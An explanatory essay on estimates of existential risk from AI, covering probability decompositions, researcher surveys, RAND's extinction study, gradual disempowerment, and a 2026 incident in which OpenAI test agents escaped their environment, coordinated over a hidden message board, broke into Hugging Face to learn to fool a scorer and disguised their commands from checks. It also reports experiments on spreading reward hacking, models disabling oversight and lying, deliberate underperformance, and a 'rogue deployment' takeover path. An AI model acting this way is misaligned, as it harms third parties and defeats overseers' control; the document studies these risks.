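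Carlsmith and Soares disagree about disempowerment because they disagree about warning shots, which are failures that do great harm but leave people able to respond. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that a warning would help, because he predicted that governments wouldn't ban the riskiest research on viruses even after COVID-19 cost around $10 trillion. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters.

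Both examples are only analogies, and nobody has direct evidence on how governments would respond to an AI system that was trying to take over. The evidence on alignment is better, but Uuk and colleagues' review found that it is still limited. So the two premises that matter most are among those with the least evidence.

Carlsmith's premises about timelines and incentives look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, now that models can finish week-long tasks and companies compete to sell AI agents. If both were certain, his other four probabilities would give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. That is roughly double his original estimate, even with no added pessimism about alignment or governments.

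### Does splitting the argument bias the answer?

Soares's main complaint about the method is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps pushes the answer down. Someone who wants to seem reasonably unsure might give each step about 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures, and suspects that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence.

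Carlsmith had anticipated this and included a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. That is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions. Soares's figures are a slightly better test. He estimated 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so splitting the argument lowered his estimate by only eight percentage points. The gap between 5% and 69% must come mostly from disagreements about AI.

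The premises aren't independent, so each probability has to take the earlier premises into account, which is hard to do in your head. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy". In the hard world, alignment difficulty, high-impact failure and disempowerment each have an 80% chance, and in the easy world each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each has a 45% chance, and multiplying those averages gives 0.45³, or about 9%. The correct probability that all three are true is (0.8³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 26%. It is higher because if alignment turns out to be difficult, you are probably in the hard world, where the other two premises are also more likely.

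Carlsmith's 65% estimate for high-impact failure already includes some of this reasoning. In his replies to Soares, he also said he was considering raising the probability of disempowerment, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where people are already losing. Doubling the disempowerment estimate to 80% would alone bring the total to about 10%.

Soares suggests also listing what survival requires. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. That seems right, because a list of steps is fair only if the outcome depends on every one of them. Nearly any AI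 takeover scenario involves great damage and a permanent loss of human power, but it is much less clear that survival depends on having 20 years.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the argument for a different reason. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the leading defences of the idea that very different goals would lead AI systems to seek power, and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, he put alignment difficulty at 0.1%, disempowerment at 0.5% and the overall risk at about 1 in 5 million.

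Thorstad pointed out in 2023 that an agent won't necessarily try to disempower humanity just because more power would help it get what it wants. More power would help almost any agent do that, including a toddler or a toad. The attempt might fail or require the agent to give up too much, or the agent might not be disposed to make it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges attempts to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power.

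Carlsmith's definition of an APS system answers some of this. He included planning and strategic awareness because his argument depends on them, and toads don't make long-term plans or understand how power would help them. Soares goes further, arguing that any AI able to design a complex machine that works in the real world must already be choosing its ideas by their consequences, which is most of what planning is. Carlsmith wasn't sure about this. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter, but they don't do all the other things that might help them survive it. An AI system could similarly be very capable within one domain without ever generalising to seeking power.

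Thorstad may be right that nobody has established the strong claim. But an unproven claim can still be fairly likely, and a probability as low as 0.1% would require strong evidence against it. His overall estimate is also very sensitive to such judgments. If he assigned 10% each to alignment difficulty and disempowerment and changed nothing else, his estimate would be about 2,000 times higher, at roughly 1 in 2,300.

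### What a 5% chance means here

Like other estimates of extinction risk, Carlsmith's figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes a claim given what they know. A person who gives an event a 5% chance should be about as surprised if it happens as they would be to draw the only red ball from a bag of twenty.

People can test subjective probabilities when there are many of them. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in twenty of the days given a 5% chance of rain. No such test is possible for an existential catastrophe, because it can happen at most once. People can judge an estimate of its probability only by the quality of the reasons and the forecaster's record on other questions.

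Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. These caveats imply that his revision from 5% to more than 10% was well within the uncertainty of the original number.

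### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking thousands of people reduces the influence of any one person's mood or friends. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey they ran in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and offered most of them $50. 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%. Randomly chosen groups of respondents answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

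| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question that assumed people would eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%, with a mean of 9%.

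The answers in the table are inconsistent, however. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Yet the narrower question, about loss of control, got higher answers, as it had in 2022. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made a particular disaster easier to imagine.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and discussed effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects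 of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. That is good evidence that researchers who were already worried did not produce the result, although nobody knows what the 85% who did not reply would have said.

A more serious problem is that AI researchers may not be good at forecasting. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but it took about three. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an October 2026 headline in Le Monde in which a mathematician complained that OpenAI had "annihilated" their field of research. This mistake is a reason not to rely too heavily on the researchers' extinction estimates, but it doesn't show that those estimates are too low, since fast progress could also bring better safety research.

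### Forecasters and newer surveys

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the experts' estimates of the risk from AI were roughly ten times higher than the superforecasters'. It isn't obvious which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and experts in a risk often chose to study it because they already thought it was large.

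The same research team found that the wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but 5% is also the sort of round number people give when they mean "unlikely".

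Newer surveys don't give a single answer either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which makes their estimates somewhat less reliable, whether high or low. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among attendees surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject. Both groups of attendees chose to spend time on AI risk, so their views are a poor guide to what researchers in general think.

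The general public is worried too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two months later, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but the surveys asked different people different questions.

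Individual estimates are even harder to compare. CBS News reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%. Klainerman lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

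Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is not independent confirmation, because they were trained on overlapping collections of human writing and their answers mostly repeat the same human opinions. Of their explanations, 18% referred to experts, surveys or similar sources.

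### What the numbers can guide

In the FAQ, Grace gives two reasons to collect guesses like these. First, they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a view of its dangers. Grace would rather use the guesses of many informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge, but recommends treating the results as a reason for careful study, not as reliable forecasts.

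The surveys make it hard to defend complete confidence either that AI is safe or that it will kill us all. Carlsmith's breakdown also suggests that research would help most on whether AI systems will seek power and whether people could stop them if they did. But neither the surveys nor the breakdown is precise enough to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one, so anyone using such numbers in a cost-benefit model needs to try a wide range of them.

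The estimates also depend on the precautions people expect. Carlsmith lowered his figure for high-impact failure partly because he expected warning shots, regulation and market pressure to make developers more careful. If a government cited the resulting 5% as a reason not to regulate, it would remove one of the precautions that lowered the estimate. Williams's 70%, by contrast, applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

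Most of these figures cover other outcomes as well as extinction. Carlsmith's definition of catastrophe and AI Impacts' main questions both include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Judging the risk of extinction separately requires asking how an AI system could kill people everywhere on Earth, including those who live far from any city.

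## RAND's study of whether AI could physically kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The study examined whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried. It did not address whether an AI would ever want to, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue about.

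Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team doubted that forecasts of AI extinction risk, which often fall between 0% and 10% by 2100, were much use for policy. A government can't use a figure like 5% to decide what to guard against. So they tried to work out how extinction could happen.

### The hypothesis and the test

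The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then looked for such a scenario, since a single convincing one would disprove the hypothesis. Even if every scenario they tried was unconvincing, the hypothesis could still be false, because they might have missed one.

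RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate alteration of the climate. They did not count the collapse of civilisation, or even the death of nearly everyone, as extinction, since Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%.

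*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly overview, points out that for humanity to go extinct, any remaining people must also be unable to feed themselves or have children. The RAND team recognised that a small, struggling population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so people could die out long after the original attack.

### What the team found

The team found nuclear war to be the least likely route to extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few weapons to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. The team did take seriously the possibility that AI could help start a nuclear war, for instance by deceiving the people who decide whether to launch.

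The team could not determine whether AI could kill everyone with engineered pathogens. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an AI system would have to reach every one. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

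The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they said it was unclear what part AI would play.

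In all three scenarios, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The fourth ability is easy to overlook. Today's AI depends on power stations, data centres and repair crews, so a system that killed most people would probably shut down before it could find the rest. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. The team could not rule extinction out for that reason, and also because of the unsettled pathogen case, the climate case, and the chance that an attacker would combine several methods.

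The list fits an AI system that starts out weak in a world that people still run. A system that had already taken control would have much less need to hide. It might also cause extinction without having that as an objective. In MIRI's example, people die as a side effect of factories whose heat and waste make the Earth uninhabitable, whereas Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident.

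### Could a superintelligence find a route nobody has listed?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main complaint is that RAND gave no reason why advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that human analysts know about. Predicting what a superintelligence would do means working out how something much smarter than humans would think.

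History gives this objection some support. A list made in 1900 of every way to destroy a city would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. But much of what RAND found is about people rather than weapons. Whatever method an AI system used, it would still have to reach people on remote islands and at research stations, and its own machines would still need power and repairs. A new technology might overcome these obstacles.

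The Observatory also argues that RAND's standard was too demanding, because people who seize power rarely kill everyone to get it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI system was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

This seems the better of the two objections, though the comparison has limits. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, while an AI system would need some force of its own or people willing to fight for it. Surrender also falls far short of extinction. But the example does show that RAND's calculations are little help in judging how hard it would be to take control, and a takeover could make the obstacles RAND found much easier to overcome.

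The Observatory concedes that calculations can do little to prove or disprove a story like this, which is some critics' main objection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) share Andreessen's objection about testability in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The three run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

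The cookie example works because people have long experience with colleagues and cookies, but they have none with superintelligence. The complaint also applies to the claim that a superintelligence would leave people alive, since nobody can test that either.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, looked for a way to study the risk of extinction from AI with formal models, without taking a position on whether the risk is real. They started from the claim that almost any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction, and worked out what a model would have to include to be useful for evaluating the arguments for that claim. They concluded that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it exists.

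"Nobody can rule it out" is a poor argument for a high probability, because it applies to countless other disasters. It is a better argument against treating RAND's three scenarios as a complete list. Even if researchers cannot test the whole problem, they can measure whether AI systems deceive people, how long they can operate without help and how many physical systems they can reach.

### Gradual disempowerment

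Both RAND and its critics imagine an AI system acting against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control, and perhaps die out, even if no AI system plots against or attacks anyone and capabilities never jump suddenly.

Kulveit and his co-authors begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. The researchers think most of us underestimate how much this need matters, because nobody has ever seen what happens without it.

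You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you earned the money to pay for it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop being the way most people get money, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on human oversight might lose out to one that lets AI make its decisions. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early signs could be misleadingly good.

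Governments would come to need their citizens less too. Some states funded by oil revenue can ignore their people because they don't depend on taxing them, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect elsewhere. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders that automated security forces might obey. People could keep voting while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians and carried out decisions, but their votes would gradually matter less.

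The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideologies that destroy their followers have usually died with them, which limited how harmful an ideology could become. That limit disappears if AI systems can create ideas and spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

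In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit calls relying on one system to correct another a shell game, because each solution moves the problem to another system under the same pressure. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them.

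In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. Critch's reasons include pollution, resource depletion and war. The paper doesn't adequately support the step from powerlessness to death, since a very rich economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output.

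### Would people really let it happen?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their wages without losing all their income. By default, humans own the AI companies, the land and the data centres, so if AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to people, although perhaps to very few of them. Davidson thinks the likely result is an extreme concentration of power, which would be terrible for most people but would not disempower everyone.

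He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete with each other until they all lost power. Their AI systems, if aligned and truthful, would warn them, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. He guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

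Formal ownership does not guarantee control, however. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example of kings supports their argument less than it first appears to, because English kings did not lose power peacefully, and one was executed.

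Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out ordinary people's reactions that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and support for new laws. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union might cushion job losses better than the United States, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely.

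This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and people would lose that leverage. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites had little lasting effect. Resistance would probably do the most good early, while employers still need human workers.

### Different dangers need different precautions

Based on the routes to extinction that RAND studied, Vermeer advises governments to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve their monitoring for pandemics. These measures would help whether the threat came from AI, a hostile state or bad luck. He also supports AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory considers his position far too relaxed.

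RAND's list of abilities suggests further precautions against an attack, such as keeping AI away from weapons and critical infrastructure, and making sure people can switch it off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also mentions kill switches and a later RAND report that set out nine ways to reduce the risk.

Kill switches would do little about gradual disempowerment. Every AI system might be doing what its owner asked, so there would be no obvious moment to use one, and eventually the economy might not work without AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work has to go into managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, restricting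 AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

They acknowledge that any rule that means giving up a lot of money creates a strong incentive to evade it, and that a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that don't. They expect restrictions on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

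Davidson thinks much of this work can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them solve it. An AI takeover might give them neither. That is a good reason to put precautions against a takeover first, but a weaker reason to delay the parts of the other agenda that need few resources, such as measuring human influence. A slow decline is hard to notice without a record of where it started. One co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, takes both dangers seriously and thinks preventing extinction should come before any other effort at resilience.

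Precautions against an attack become more urgent as AI systems get closer to having the abilities on RAND's list. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could threaten humanity. But Axios noted recent cases in which AI agents had acted maliciously on their own.

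## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face and what today's failures show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can run commands and use tools on a computer. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The attack damaged computers and data and came nowhere near causing extinction, but people who worry about advanced AI think the same faults could be fatal in a more capable system.

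### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, measures how good a model is at hacking. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI says in its own report on the incident that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

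*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

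The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

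OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core computer clusters, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because a security alert on 27 June had led its staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

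The incident changed behaviour. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development and that more than 100 companies signed an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's expectation that warning shots would make developers more careful. But *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's failures only because the agents hit another company. A failure that stays inside one company may not warn anyone else.

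### The argument from July to extinction

The argument is that OpenAI's training produced agents that knowingly broke the rules to get a better score, and that companies will train much more capable agents, probably in similar ways. If those agents are just as misaligned, people may not be able to detect or stop them, and the result could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn on the incident in the debate over slowing frontier AI, and a Chinese safety framework cites similar behaviour.

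There is good evidence that the agents knowingly broke the rules, at least in the sense that they wrote so in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added "peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing the tests for its own code. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days and tried to disguise their actions. Cotra thinks another jump like that could motivate agents to maintain a "rogue deployment", copies running inside an AI company without its knowledge. These could recruit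 newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research. If governments and armies had come to depend on the company's systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would quite likely be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months unless security improved dramatically.

Cotra's 50% is an impression, not a measurement or a probability. She was mostly comparing motives and cooperation, and the second half could be much harder than the first. The July agents had little of what RAND thinks an AI system would need to cause extinction. They weren't trying to kill anyone, they controlled no weapons or factories, and they relied on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something at OpenAI ended their runs, and the attack faded. However,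 the agents got better at hiding their actions from automated checks. At least 96 transcripts showed commands different from the ones the agents had run, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests of this trick.

### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability, and had given them only brief, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in Codex, its coding product. With that setup, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level. A second AI model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

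This is a big reduction from fairly ordinary measures, and it counts against the idea that these models attack whatever they can reach. But some risk remains. If one run in 100 broke out during testing and one in 10,000 did so with the usual safeguards, a million runs with those safeguards on equally tempting tasks would still produce about 100 break-outs. In July, it took only one agent to start the main message board.

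The safeguards also protect customers, whereas the takeover Cotra describes would start with models that a company is still training or testing. In Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf points out that it is hard to impose such measures on everyone who runs an open model, which people can download and modify. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* argues that guardrails make models look aligned when companies have only controlled them. OpenAI's result can't settle that, because better instructions might change what a model is trying to do or just make it more cautious.

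Impossible tasks also explain a lot about what happened in July. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents can face such tasks outside hacking tests too. In May, an OpenAI agent in training was asked to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through its restrictions to reach them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

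The finding that should worry OpenAI most comes from its own review of training. Over part of one training run behind the main model, agents probed systems they weren't supposed to touch more and more often, and some earned rewards for it. So training had strengthened the habit before the test began. A developer can remove rewards for cheating once it finds them, but OpenAI says that at the scale on which it trains, it's difficult to make sure every task is solvable.

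Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each of these causes contributed. The main model was an internal prototype, and OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could no longer run it.

### Would a narrow aim keep people safe?

The agents were trying to get a pass mark. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, though they had no time to check the results closely. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no connection to its task. Another agent suggested emailing a real researcher from a compromised account, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering. It's hard to infer from this behavior that an AI would try to kill everyone.

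Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a machine like that, though. In the same classification, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This looks like agents with a very ordinary aim pursuing instrumental goals. It also fits Thorstad's caution, because seeking some extra resources is much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

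Cotra thinks the main mitigating factor is that the agents barely thought about people at all, but she doubts that would last. They planned around an automated scorer because the paper described one, and she expects they would have worked just as hard to fool human reviewers if it had described those instead. That is plausible, since the same models give relationship advice, which clearly requires some understanding of how people think. But nobody has tested it, and the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

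### Experiments on cheating among agents

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions against concluding from what happened in July that bad behaviour spreads among agents, because agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the message board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, and they may have been the ones most inclined to cheat anyway.

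An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the predictions and analysis for each experiment beforehand. Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

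| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing no cheat on the previous one | 32% |

The AI reviewer had rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

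These results make it much more likely that the message board itself changed what agents did in July. They don't show that the agents had hostile goals. Agents often said they cheated because the record marked the cheat as accepted, which suggests they took this as permission. Of 68 lone agents told only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw neither that sentence nor any cheat.

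Some of the evidence was encouraging. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. One model's good record in one kind of task gives little reason to trust its successors, but it shows that building capable AI doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

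Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which one of 100 research agents found, on its own, a way to pass off false proofs as real ones. The system saved the fakes in a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

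### What carries over to more capable systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues wrote the report with advice from a panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

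The report came out five months before the attack and relied largely on laboratory evidence. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models switched off a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. In others, models did worse than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues judged that models that did such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that agents lost track of long tasks. Part of that judgment is already out of date, because the July agents kept projects going for days by passing notes to their successors, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack.

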